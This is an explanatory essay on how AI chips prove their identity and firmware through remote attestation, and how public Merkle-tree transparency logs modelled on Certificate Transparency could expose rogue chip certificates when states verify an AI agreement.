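# Transparency logs for chip identity keys and firmware measurements

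## How a chip proves what it is, and what its maker could falsify

Remote attestation lets a computer show a distant party what hardware it is and what software it runs. As the computer starts, its chip records the software, puts the record into a report, and signs the report with a secret key that should never leave the chip. The chip's maker has vouched for that key in advance. Businesses can use these reports to decide which laptops to admit to a network, or to release confidential data only to a machine in a known state.

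States might one day use signed reports from chips to check on each other's AI. An agreement that limited how anyone trains or deploys large AI models would need some way to establish what the chips in a rival's data centres are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists security features inside the chips as one of six possible ways. But a signed report is only as trustworthy as the company behind the key. A transparency log could provide a check on that company. It is a public list that its operator can add to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Certificate Transparency already uses such logs to provide a check on the certificates that identify websites.

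In a simple case, one vendor makes AI chips, certifies their keys and signs their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls each chip. It has sold one million chips to two rival states, A and B. Both have promised not to carry out certain kinds of training, and each must be able to trust the reports from chips in the other's data centres.

### One attestation, step by step

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a standard. It sorts the parties by what each one produces. The attester is the device, which produces the signed report, or attestation. An endorser vouches for the device's ability to report truthfully. A reference value provider supplies the values that acceptable software should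 yield. The verifier uses the endorsement and the reference values to assess the report, and a relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion. One party can fill several roles. States A and B are each verifier and relying party for the other's chips. The vendor is both endorser and reference value provider, roles that the RFC describes as typically a manufacturer's.

Suppose A wants to check a chip in B's data centre. When the chip powers on, it runs a small program that the factory fixed in read-only memory (ROM). Before handing over control to the next program, the bootloader, the ROM program measures it by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. The bootloader then measures whatever it loads, and the process repeats up to the operating system. A layer must not be able to alter its own measurement, so the layer below either signs the measurement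 or stores it where the measured layer can't change it. Nothing measures the ROM program, so A has only the endorser's assurance about it.

A now sends the chip a nonce, which is an unpredictable random number. The chip puts the nonce, the measurements and its own identity into a report and signs it with the private half of its endorsement key. A can check the signature with the public half. Here, "endorsement key" means any long-lived key that is held in a chip and whose public half the vendor certifies. (The Trusted Platform Module standard, which covers a common kind of security chip, uses the term more narrowly.) Because the signed report contains the nonce, A knows that the signature is newer than the nonce. The measurements may be much older, since the chip could have taken them at boot months earlier.

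A has never seen this chip's public key before, so it needs a chip certificate, the vendor's signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a certificate for a public key "whose corresponding private key is only known inside the device's hardware". A checks the vendor's signature against its trust anchor, a vendor key that it stored beforehand.

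Finally, A compares the measurements with the reference values, the published hashes that approved firmware should produce. If they match, A concludes that a genuine chip in B's data centre is running approved firmware.

### AMD's chain of keys

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a key hierarchy in commercial use. The keys support SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors that encrypts a customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company hosting it cannot read its memory. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) judge that the equivalent designs from Intel and Arm differ mostly in naming and firmware interfaces. AMD's server processors are not AI accelerators, but Baker and colleagues list NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the AI chip designers that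 have built or announced related features.

| Key | What it signs | How many exist | Certificate lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD Root Key (ARK) | The certificate of the signing key below it | One per product family | 25 years |
| AMD SEV Key (ASK) | The certificates of individual chips | One per product family | 25 years |
| Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) | Attestation reports | One per chip and firmware version | 7 years |

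The bottom key, the VCEK, is unusual because it changes with the chip's firmware. AMD fuses secrets into each chip during manufacture, and the chip uses a one-way function to derive the VCEK from those secrets and the version numbers of its installed firmware. An update that raises a version number therefore gives the chip a new key. Someone who learnt the old key through a vulnerability in the old firmware cannot compute the new one from it, and a verifier can refuse any report signed under a version with known vulnerabilities. However, Asad and colleagues cite researchers who extracted the secret seed from an early generation of these processors using software alone.

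A verifier reads the chip's identifier and version numbers from the report and requests the matching certificate from AMD's Key Distribution System. It then checks that the root key matches the one it already holds, that the root key signed the ASK's certificate, that the ASK signed the chip's certificate, and that the chip's key signed the report. AMD generates each chip certificate on request and does not store it in the system. It also certifies chip keys for unreleased firmware, so that customers can fetch the certificate before the update arrives. To do that, AMD must hold, for every chip, either a table of future public keys or a secret from which it can derive them. The specification does not state which. If it is a secret, AMD could perhaps sign in a real chip's name without issuing a false certificate. A certificate log would handle such a copied key differently from a false certificate.

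The report also contains a hash, but it is not a hash of AMD's firmware. It covers the customer's virtual machine. As the processor loads that machine into memory, it folds each page into a running digest:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), page address, page type, permissions)

Loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses changes the final SHA-384 hash. The customer calculates the expected hash beforehand, which requires every build of a given component to be byte-for-byte identical. The customer, rather than AMD, is therefore the reference value provider for this part.

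The attestation report identifies AMD's own firmware by version numbers. Two earlier generations of chips have one each for the bootloader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode, and newer chips add a fifth component. Two different builds that AMD signed under the same version numbers could therefore produce the same VCEK and the same version fields. A version number is enough for a customer who wants to know whether AMD has fixed a bug, but a state that suspects AMD of making two such builds would need a hash.

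### Where the verifier takes the vendor's word

All these checks can pass even when the report is false. A valid signature shows that the signer holds the private key matching the certificate, but the vendor is the one asserting that the key exists only inside a chip. Asad and colleagues write that a valid signature proves the report came from genuine AMD hardware, but their assumptions include that AMD built no backdoors into the silicon, keeps its root keys secure and serves authentic certificates. They describe the result as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. That works well for a cloud customer who fears the hosting company, but less well for a state whose rival may have influence over the vendor.

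A rogue key has a valid chip certificate but is not confined to a genuine chip. One source is rogue issuance, in which someone uses the vendor's signing key to certify a key that is in no genuine chip. RFC 9334 touches on this danger in its advice on factory procedure. When a chip generates its own key, the public half must still reach the endorser safely, or an attacker may "get a key endorsed that the attacker controls". That attacker has to interfere with the path between chip and endorser, whereas a dishonest endorser can sign a rogue key directly.

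Suppose B obtains 5,000 rogue keys. It loads them onto ordinary servers, which answer A's nonces just as AI chips would and report approved firmware and harmless work. Meanwhile B moves 5,000 genuine chips, one in every two hundred, out of A's sight and trains whatever it likes on them. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of AI chips as thousands of chips over multiple months, so a fraud of this size could defeat the kind of agreement they have in mind.

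A also relies on the vendor for the reference value. A hash identifies a piece of software without revealing what the software does, so a hash alone can't show whether a program has a backdoor. Targeted firmware carries the vendor's valid signature, but the vendor (or whoever has its key) made it for only a few targets. On B's chips, it might omit prohibited training runs from the activity records that A relies on. Malicious firmware can also harm the chips' owner, for instance by leaking B's models to A.

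Targeted firmware has a different hash from the ordinary release, so A's comparison should catch it. The comparison will fail if the vendor has added the extra hash to the reference values it gives A, if reports carry only version numbers, or if the malicious code runs so early in the boot sequence that it reports its own hash and can misstate it. Baker and colleagues liken this last possibility to malware that conceals its own presence. To detect such code, they suggest stripping sample chips down layer by layer and scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part with the first-stage bootloader.

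Rogue issuance requires a separate certificate for each imaginary chip, thousands in B's case, whereas one signed firmware image can run on any number of real chips. A search for rogue certificates therefore has many chances to succeed, while a search for targeted firmware may have only one.

The two states could try to avoid relying on the vendor by using verifiers that store the public keys of individual devices and trust only those keys, which Birkholz and colleagues describe. They would then be trusting a fixed set of machines rather than everything the manufacturer might certify. But someone would still have to establish that each stored key belongs to a sound device, either by asking the endorser or by analysing the device's security. Asking the endorser means relying on the vendor again, and analysing a million chips would be a very large programme of inspection.

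### Who might be behind a false certificate

A false certificate could come from a vendor cheating on its own initiative, a vendor compelled by its government, or a thief or insider using the vendor's signing key. The certificate looks the same in each case, but these parties differ in what else they can falsify and in whether anyone at the company would want to expose the fraud.

The vendor has the most ways to cheat. It controls the keys, factory records, serial numbers and reference values, so it can falsify them all and still make them agree. It can also weaken the silicon while leaving every certificate true. It seems to have little commercial motive to cheat, since it could lose both A and B as customers if exposed, but neither state will want to base an arms-control agreement on a guess about motive.

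A vendor compelled to commit fraud has the same technical means as one that chooses to. If it is headquartered in A, A's government may be able to order it to certify rogue keys for A's use, or to sign a special build for B's chips, and to keep both secret. B bears nearly all of that risk, so the same chip certificate is weaker evidence for B than for A. If the vendor is instead based in a third country, that country's government may be able to give the order, so both rivals have to consider its loyalties. The vendor's staff may comply unwillingly and do only what the order demands. If they sign the certificates but don't alter the production records, the two will no longer match. Such a vendor might welcome a system that prevented it from complying secretly.

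A thief who has only a copy of AMD's ASK could sign certificates for any number of invented processors but could not add those processors to AMD's records. According to AMD, its distribution system returns an error for a device identifier that does not exist. A verifier that fetches every certificate directly from AMD would therefore notice an invented chip, while one that accepts a certificate supplied with the report would not. Fetching certificates from AMD gives no protection if AMD itself is the forger. An insider who can use the signing equipment but has no copy of the key has to work through machinery that the company can monitor. The vendor can help expose either the thief or the insider, because it knows which chips it made and could recognize a forged certificate if someone showed it one.

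### Managing keys when the designer is the suspect

Baker and colleagues briefly address a distrusted vendor in an appendix. Their paper draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and they released it before formal peer review. They note that much research on hardware security treats the factory or the assembly company as untrusted. Distrusting the designer as well adds several problems, and they put key management first. Someone has to generate the chips' private keys securely, and something has to stop the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates. Their remedy for such abuse is revocation, the withdrawal of a key's authority. They find this encouraging because cryptographic systems commonly support revocation already, so a stolen key need not become a permanent weakness. One of their proposals for distrusted reference values is that the two sides create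 them jointly.

According to a footnote, revocation could also transfer the power to approve firmware from the vendor to a chosen verifier. In the example, the chips in B's data centres would stop accepting the vendor's signature and accept only firmware that A had approved. The vendor, or a thief with its old signing key, could then no longer give those chips a special build. However, A could block any update to B's chips, including an urgent repair. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. Requiring signatures from both A and B would fit that advice better than a transfer to A alone, although either state could still block an update.

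The transfer also takes place on vendor-designed hardware, and an undisclosed second approval key in the ROM would survive it. Baker and colleagues accept that a state in this position must check both that the manufactured chips match the claimed design and that the claimed design has no backdoor. They rate the methods for these checks as technically ambitious. If the checks reveal a flaw in the ROM, no update can fix it. Replacing the million chips in the example would cost $30 billion, based on the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues use for an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

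Revocation is less effective against rogue issuance. AMD can make a genuine chip stop accepting a firmware key, but a rogue key on an ordinary server has no chip to enforce such a restriction, so verifiers have to refuse its certificate. AMD publishes a revocation list for each product, but it gives every chip certificate the serial number zero. Lists in the standard format identify certificates by issuer and serial number, so revoking only one chip's certificate looks difficult. AMD could revoke the ASK, which would stop a thief who had copied it, but every genuine chip in that product family would then need a new certificate under a new signing key.

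Somebody has to identify a rogue certificate before it can be revoked. A sees B's chip certificates only one chip at a time, when they arrive with reports or when A requests them, and a rogue certificate passes the same cryptographic checks as a genuine one.

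## How a public log would record chip certificates

The web ran into this problem in 2011. A browser relies on certificate authorities, companies that certify which public key belongs to which website, much as a chip vendor certifies which keys belong to its chips. According to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, browsers trusted several hundred authorities, any of which could certify a key for any website. A false certificate from one of them passed every check a browser made.

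### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm that investigated the company, dates the first intrusion into its network to 17 June 2011 and the first rogue certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar's staff found 128 rogue certificates during a routine check on 19 July and revoked them. They found more over the next ten days and came to believe they had contained the breach. They had missed a certificate valid for Google's websites, and someone used it for weeks to intercept the connections of people in Iran. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses.

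The fraud came to light because Google's browser, Chrome, contained a list of acceptable certificates for Google's own sites. Chrome warned a user in Iran, who posted about the warning on a forum. The certificate was 49 days old when its contents became public on 28 August. Most other websites had no such list to protect them.

DigiNotar could not work out what it had signed. The investigators' interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), states that the serial number of the Google certificate was missing from the company's records. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out others. The certificate servers stored their own activity records, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering, so a clean record did not rule out misuse. They also thought that the software could have produced certificates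 identical to genuine ones, including the serial number, except for the key. An intruder with control of a chip vendor's servers could likewise alter its production records.

DigiNotar's revocation service did not help at first, because such servers returned "good" by default for any serial number they had no record of. On 1 September the company changed the response for all unknown numbers to "revoked". AMD could not do the same, because all its chip certificates have the serial number zero. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. Laurie recounts that this stopped the Dutch from, among other things, clearing customs electronically and buying electricity on the international market, because their government also used DigiNotar certificates. The company was bankrupt by 20 September.

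That November, two Google engineers circulated a remedy. *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) proposed that every website certificate should appear in a public log, that browsers should reject any certificate without proof of its entry, and that website owners should search the log for certificates they had not requested. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a developed version in 2013 as RFC 6962, *Certificate Transparency*. RFC 9162, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), later replaced it. Both RFCs have experimental status.

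### A Merkle tree with eight entries

A public log can store its records in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash summarizes the hashes below it. Checking the tree takes much less data than the simplest method, in which everyone repeatedly downloads the whole log and compares each copy with the last one and with other people's. Laurie rejects that method for the web as very wasteful of bandwidth and storage.

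Suppose a log contains eight chip certificates, d0 to d7. RFC 9162 gives two rules for building the tree, where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes:

leaf hash = H(0x00, entry)

node hash = H(0x01, left hash, right hash)

The operator computes the eight leaf hashes, h0 to h7. It then hashes them in pairs, so that h01 = H(0x01, h0, h1), and repeats this with the resulting hashes until one remains, the root.

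```
                  root8
               /         \
          h0123           h4567
          /   \           /   \
       h01     h23     h45     h67
       / \     / \     / \     / \
      h0 h1   h2 h3   h4 h5   h6 h7
      |  |    |  |    |  |    |  |
      d0 d1   d2 d3   d4 d5   d6 d7
```

The whole tree takes fifteen hash computations, and changing one bit of any certificate changes the root. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the operator splits the list at the largest power of two below its length and builds each part by the same rules, so the number of entries determines the shape of the tree. Seven entries, for example, split into four and three.

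The operator signs the root hash together with the number of entries to produce a checkpoint. In Certificate Transparency, the checkpoint is called a signed tree head and also includes the time. This one signature commits the operator to all eight certificates and their order.

Suppose a verifier has a checkpoint of size 8 and wants to know whether d5 is in the log. The inclusion proof consists of three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The verifier computes h5 from the certificate itself and then works upwards:

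h45 = H(0x01, h4, h5)

h4567 = H(0x01, h45, h67)

root = H(0x01, h0123, h4567)

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, d5 is in the log. The verifier never needs to see the other seven certificates.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the verifier kept a checkpoint from when the log had four entries. Its root, root4, is the hash now labelled h0123. The proof from size 4 to size 8 is the single hash h4567. The verifier computes H(0x01, root4, h4567) and compares the result with root8. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order.

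Most consistency proofs are longer, because the old root usually does not appear in the new tree. The proof from size 6 to size 8, for instance, consists of h45, h67 and h0123. The verifier combines h0123 with h45 to recreate the old root, then uses all three hashes to recreate the new one.

Forging an inclusion proof would require a hash collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Suppose someone who has downloaded the whole log finds d5 in the sixth place, but a dishonest operator gives the verifier a proof that a different certificate, x, is there. The log and the proof both give root8. If they reach it from different pairs of hashes, those pairs are a collision. If the pairs are the same, the same comparison applies one level down, at h4567, and so on. If there is no collision at any higher level, x and d5 must have the same hash, which is a collision because they are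 different certificates. For SHA-256, the generic way to find a collision takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

The consistency proof is secure for the same reason. If the operator had replaced d2 after adding the fourth entry, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to root4. The operator would then need another hash that, combined with root4, still gave the new root, which would again be a collision.

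The two prefixes, 0x00 and 0x01, prevent an easier way to fake an entry. Without them, the operator could join h4 and h5 into one string and present it as an entry, since the string's hash would be h45, a real node of the tree.

The argument depends on somebody having the full list of entries. An operator could sign a root for a tree whose entries it never publishes. Only a monitor, a party that downloads all the entries and rebuilds the tree, would find that the root does not match.

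### From the factory to the verifier

Laurie and colleagues describe logging as a general mechanism for any binary data, provided that the log has some rule about what to admit. For the million chips sold to states A and B, logging could work as follows.

1. At the factory, the vendor signs the chip certificate and submits it to the log, along with the certificates that link it to the vendor's root key.
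2. The log's operator checks that the chain leads to that root key, appends the certificate and signs a new checkpoint.
3. The operator returns the entry's position, its inclusion proof and the checkpoint. The vendor stores all three on the chip's board or sends them to the customer with the certificate.
4. When A sends a nonce to a chip in B's data centre, the computer that hosts the chip returns the signed report, the certificate chain, the inclusion proof and the checkpoint.
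5. A checks the report and the certificate chain as before. It then hashes the certificate, follows the proof up to the root, and checks the operator's signature on the checkpoint.

In the second step, the operator does not judge whether the key is in a real chip. On the web, the chain check mainly keeps out junk. ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2012), Langley's notes for a talk to the IETF, describes a low bar for adding a root key to a log's list, because being on the list gives the key no authority. RFC 9162 also requires the operator to store the whole chain, so that a certificate authority cannot avoid blame for what it signed. In a log of AMD's certificates, the chain would show which signing key had certified each chip.

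B's computer can safely carry the proof even though A distrusts B, because the check will fail if B alters the proof. If B loses the proof, anyone with a copy of the log can compute another.

*Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda, 2025) describes a working service on this pattern that lets people look up each other's encryption keys by email address. Each reply contains the key, the position of its entry, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint. The user's program has the log's public key built in and can check the reply without contacting the log again. A would want the same arrangement, because requesting each proof from the log would show the operator which of B's chips A was inspecting. RFC 9162 warns of a similar leak on the web, where a browser that requests a proof reveals which site its user has visited.

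A chip could still be in use when the checkpoint stored with it is years old. A would have a more recent checkpoint, so it would also need a consistency proof between the two. Alternatively, B's computer could periodically fetch a fresh inclusion proof, without any change to the chip.

A state could also keep the entire log. If each certificate took up two kilobytes, a million would take up two gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A could then look up B's certificates directly and compute any proof it needed. The tree would still be useful, because A and B could confirm that their copies matched by comparing 32 bytes. Short proofs would matter more for verifiers that can't store the whole log, such as a small inspection device or another chip.

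The log protects A only if A refuses certificates that come without a proof. B then has three options for the 5,000 rogue keys in the earlier example, which match the three cases Laurie and Langley describe for a dishonest certificate authority. B can keep the rogue certificates out of the log, but A will then reject them. B can have them entered, but they will stay visible to anyone who reads the log. Or B can persuade the operator to sign a checkpoint for a false version of the log. A might then accept the certificates for a while, but it would hold the operator's signature on a root that doesn't match the public log. A has to compare checkpoints with others to discover the mismatch.

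Chips that the vendor sold before the log existed would need entries too, and the vendor could submit their certificates in bulk. On the web, RFC 9162 lets anyone submit a certificate, and the same rule would be useful here. If A found a certificate in B's data centre that the vendor had left out, A could submit it to the log.

### Promises and proofs

Website certificates generally come with a log's promise to include them, instead of proof that it has. Laurie and Langley first wanted a proof with every certificate, even though website owners would have to wait for the log's next periodic signature. Certificate authorities objected to the delay. Laurie explains that a reliable log needs copies in several places, and the operator must bring them into agreement before giving a new entry a position. This is usually quick, but it could take hours or days after a network or server failure.

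Certificate Transparency therefore uses a signed certificate timestamp, which is the log operator's signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. The operator returns the timestamp at once. The timestamp usually goes inside the certificate, since that requires no change to web servers. But the authority then needs the timestamp to finish the certificate, and it must submit a certificate to get the timestamp. So it first submits a precertificate, which has the same contents but which browsers won't accept.

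According to ImperialViolet, the merge delay is how long someone can use an unpublished certificate. Laurie and colleagues calculate the worst case as twice the delay, because an operator may also hand out a checkpoint as old as the delay allows. Apple accepts logs of the older design with a delay of up to 24 hours, so the worst case is 48 hours. Its limit for logs of a newer design is one minute.

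These limits assume that the operator keeps its promise. A dishonest operator could sign a timestamp and never add the certificate. To catch this, a browser has to save the timestamp, wait for the delay to pass and request an inclusion proof, but an attacker who controls the user's network connection can block that request. Browsers therefore don't rely on one operator. transparency.dev's guide *Certificate Transparency* reports that Chrome and Safari require timestamps from at least two logs.

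A gap of 48 hours would matter little in a fraud that has to continue for months. The unfulfilled promise is more dangerous, because A would have to save a timestamp for every chip it inspected and check each one later. A can avoid that work by accepting only inclusion proofs, which take longer to get. The vendor has less reason to object to this delay than a certificate authority does. A website owner may want a certificate within minutes, but a chip still has to be packaged, tested and shipped before anyone switches it on. The vendor could submit each day's certificates as a batch and collect the proofs the next morning.

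Several newer logs work without timestamps. According to Valsorda, this is one of the main differences between Certificate Transparency and the general-purpose logs that grew out of it. His own server makes a user wait until the new key is in the log, and it can publish a checkpoint every second. He also describes the Go Checksum Database, in which Google records a hash of each published module, or code package, for the Go programming language. Go's download tool checks an inclusion proof for every module it fetches. Sigsum, a log for signatures on software and other files, also has no timestamps. A poster by Möller, of the Swedish company Glasklar Teknik, shows Sigsum's "proof of logging", a short text file that contains the entry, the log's size and root hash, the signatures and the list of node hashes.

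### Merkle Tree Certificates

A certificate authority can currently sign a certificate and then fail to log it. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) proposes a format that makes logging part of issuance. Each authority keeps its own log of everything it issues. To issue a certificate, it adds an entry and signs the new state of the log, which certifies every entry in it. Other parties, called cosigners, check that no earlier entry has been changed or removed and add their own signatures. The finished certificate contains the certified information, an inclusion proof and the signatures.

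The authority also signs parts of the tree, which shortens the proofs. If d4 to d7 are the latest batch in the tree of eight, the authority signs h4567, and the inclusion proof for d5 is just h4 and h67.

The design is mainly a response to the size of new signatures. Today's smallest common signatures are 64 bytes, while ML-DSA-44, one of the replacements meant to withstand quantum computers, needs 2,420 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, a certificate with one signature from the authority and two signed timestamps would carry 7,260 bytes of signatures. Benjamin and colleagues also describe an even smaller certificate with no signatures. The authority regularly marks a log size as a landmark, and browsers download the corresponding hashes in the background. A website can then send a browser only the certified information and an inclusion proof that leads to one of those hashes.

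This could suit chips well. A vendor could set a landmark after each production batch, and A could load the new hashes into its verifiers after checking the cosigners' signatures. In a batch of 50,000 chips, each chip would need a proof of about 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. A thief with the vendor's signing key could no longer produce an acceptable certificate alone, because the cosigners would have to sign a version of the log that contained it. The vendor could still sign a secret version of its log, so A's protection would depend on which cosigners it chose. A could insist on being one of them.

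Benjamin and colleagues allow operators to delete entries that expired long ago, to keep logs small. Two rivals in an arms-control agreement would probably want to forbid this, since an expired entry might be the only evidence of an old fraud.

The format is not yet a standard: the July 2026 revision is an Internet-Draft from an IETF working group, written by people at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and the software firm Geomys. The group intends it for the standards track, but the draft expires on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The IETF allows such drafts to be cited only as work in progress. The two states would not have to wait for the standard, because an ordinary log, with a rule that every certificate must come with an inclusion proof, already forces the vendor to log each certificate before a chip can use it.

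### One million chips and their firmware updates

Each level of the tree adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, so a log of one million certificates needs at most 20 hashes per proof, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. In a tree of exactly one million entries, 983,040 need all 20 hashes, while the last 64 need only 12 because they are in a shallower part of the tree. A consistency proof can be one hash longer, for a maximum of 672 bytes. An inclusion proof with a checkpoint and a conventional signature takes about a kilobyte.

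If the vendor follows AMD's design, each chip needs a new certificate after every update that raises a version number, so a log of a million chips will grow beyond a million entries. Six such updates over the chips' lifetime would bring it to seven million. The total could be far higher, because every combination of version numbers has its own key. With five versions of each of four firmware components, a single chip could have 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 keys. Many of those combinations would never occur in practice, but the vendor could certify any of them.

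| What the log contains, for one million chips | Entries | Longest inclusion proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One certificate per chip | 1 million | 20 hashes, 640 bytes |
| The original certificate and one for each of six updates | 7 million | 23 hashes, 736 bytes |
| One certificate for every combination of five versions of four components | 625 million | 30 hashes, 960 bytes |

The proofs barely grow as the log gets larger, so the verifier has little extra work. Most of the added work falls to whoever reads the log. Laurie warns that if logs become too large for anyone to watch, they "may as well not exist". At two kilobytes per certificate, the largest log in the table would take up 1.25 terabytes. A state could easily store that, but the number of entries would no longer match the number of chips, so a reader would have to group the entries by chip before counting chips.

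The vendor would also have to decide when to log the new certificates. If it generated them only on request, as AMD does, the first request after an update would have to wait for the next checkpoint. It could instead log all million certificates before releasing the update, which seems feasible because AMD already certifies keys for unreleased firmware. Logging in advance would also prevent B from delaying or avoiding an entry through how it schedules its updates. Either way, the vendor should produce only one certificate for each key. A second certificate with a different date would have a different leaf hash, so the existing proof would not be valid for it.

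Updates help A if it refuses reports from outdated firmware, because a rogue key that imitates one firmware version then soon becomes useless. B would have to get 5,000 new certificates into the log after every update, and readers would have another chance to notice them each time.

A different chip design would avoid the extra entries. The vendor could certify one permanent key per chip, and the chip could use that key to certify its own firmware-specific keys. The log would then need only a million entries, and firmware updates would not involve the vendor's signing key. However, anyone who extracted a permanent key could certify any number of further keys without adding them to the log, whereas AMD's approach requires every new key to appear there.

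### Presence and order, but not truth

A valid inclusion proof shows that one exact certificate was in the list when the operator signed the checkpoint. A forged certificate with a genuine serial number but a different key has a different hash, so it would need its own entry. Inclusion proofs would therefore have helped with the lookalike certificates that DigiNotar's software might have produced.

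Consistency proofs fix the order of the entries. If A received a checkpoint of size 1,000,000 on 1 March, every entry after the first 1,000,000 must have joined the log after the operator signed that checkpoint. The vendor therefore can't insert a new certificate among those for last year's chips. The times recorded in the entries are weaker evidence, because the operator writes them and RFC 9162 does not require entries to be in strict chronological order. A can be confident about dates only where its own saved checkpoints support them.

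A log of this kind can't provide a short proof that an entry is absent. If A wants to know whether the vendor has issued a second certificate for the same chip, somebody has to read all the entries. For revoked certificates, Laurie and Langley suggested that the operator sort the list and build the tree from the sorted entries. The operator can then prove that a certificate is not on the list by showing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. A revocation list sorted by certificate hash would also work for AMD's chips, despite their identical serial numbers. But the operator would have to rebuild the list after each revocation, and verifiers would always need the latest version.

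A log also cannot show that an entry is true. Laurie and colleagues state that logs do not detect false certificates and that interested parties have to look for them. If browsers had required logging in July 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to enter the false Google certificate in a public log. Google knew which certificates it had ordered, so it could have spotted the false one within a day or two. State A has no such knowledge of B's chips, so it cannot tell from entry d5 whether the private key is inside a chip or in a file on one of B's servers.

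## Which rogue keys a log can expose

State A cannot see where a private key is, but the log could still discourage fraud, because anyone may read a rogue certificate once it is there. The argument for logging chip certificates has five premises:

1. Verifiers reject every certificate that is not in the log.
2. Everyone sees the same log.
3. Someone can tell a false entry from a true one.
4. Someone looks in time for the discovery to matter.
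5. Discovery costs the culprit more than the fraud is worth.

If all five are true, a vendor, government or thief considering a rogue certificate should expect to lose by it, although the log does not stop them. In *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey*, Möller (2025) makes the same point about Sigsum, the log for software signatures. Sigsum does not prevent an attack with a malicious update, but the people who watch the log can find out about it.

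The argument covers only frauds that need a false certificate, and some of the most useful frauds do not need one.

### Verifiers that skip the check

On the web, a few browser makers could impose logging on nearly everyone, but chips have no equivalent of the browser. Asad and colleagues list six steps for verifying an AMD report and further duties for the verifier. None of these involves checking a log, so software that follows their procedure would accept an unlogged certificate.

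A can write its own verifier and reject such certificates, so two states could satisfy this premise more easily than the web did. But A may depend on verifiers written by others. Suppose B's data centre admits a chip to a cluster only after a neighbouring chip has checked its attestation, and A receives only a count of the admitted chips. If the neighbour's check doesn't require an inclusion proof, the count could include a chip with an unlogged rogue key that A's own verifier would have rejected.

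Exemptions would also weaken the rule. If A accepted unlogged certificates for chips sold before the log opened, a dishonest vendor could backdate a new certificate to qualify, because the vendor writes the date in it. AMD already sets the start of each certificate's validity one day before the real date of issue, to allow for computers whose clocks disagree, and backdating by three years would be just as easy. A doesn't need to waive the rule while the log is offline, because the proof arrives with the chip's report.

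### Signing keys that bypass the log

A vendor's root key can certify several signing keys, and a log might cover only some of them. AMD has one signing key that certifies individual chips. *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a second, under the same root, that certifies keys belonging to cloud companies. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD offers these keys because some cloud companies don't want reports to reveal which physical chip is running. The certificate for such a key contains the company's name and the firmware versions, but no chip identifier.

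A log that covers only AMD's chip certificates would miss these certificates, although a verifier that trusts AMD's root could accept them. Logging them too would achieve little, because one entry covers any number of machines, and B could load the same key onto 5,000 ordinary servers without adding another entry. A would do better to refuse this kind of certificate.

Intel has a similar arrangement for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects programs in sealed-off regions of memory called enclaves. Intel's certificate specification for SGX (Intel, 2020) places two subordinate authorities under one root, one to certify machines with a single processor and one to certify machines with several. Their certificates have a path length of zero, so neither can create further authorities below itself. The root has no such restriction and could certify a third authority in secret. A should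 therefore require a log entry for any chip certificate that leads back to the root, whichever authority signed it.

Intel's machines also certify keys themselves. Intel certifies one key for each machine and firmware level, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and the machine uses the PCK to certify the attestation key that signs its reports. According to Intel, this last step happens in an enclave on the machine, so a log of Intel's certificates would not record it. Someone with a single PCK could certify thousands of attestation keys without adding an entry to the log. A verifier can limit the damage by counting distinct PCKs instead of attestation keys, since every report must still lead back to a PCK certificate.

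### Frauds that leave an entry

Rogue issuance is the fraud a log handles best. B's 5,000 imaginary chips need 5,000 log entries if each has its own key. But A still has to recognize these entries as false. If it does, they are lasting evidence of which signing key the culprit used, and the vendor can't quietly delete them.

The culprit could instead certify a second key under the identifier of a real chip. This keeps the number of chips in the log unchanged, which would be attractive if the two states had agreed on a total. However, anyone can find the conflict without factory records by sorting the entries by chip identifier and firmware version and looking for two different public keys in the same group. An ordinary laptop could do this for a million entries.

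(The identifier here is the chip's own serial number, not the certificate's.)

Some duplicates in a log are harmless. AMD generates a new certificate at each request, so a log could contain several for one key with different dates. Two different keys for the same chip and version would be suspicious, because two chips are unlikely to share an identifier by accident. AMD's newer processors have random 8-byte identifiers, which allow 2^64 values, so the chance of any two matching among a million chips is about one in 37 million.

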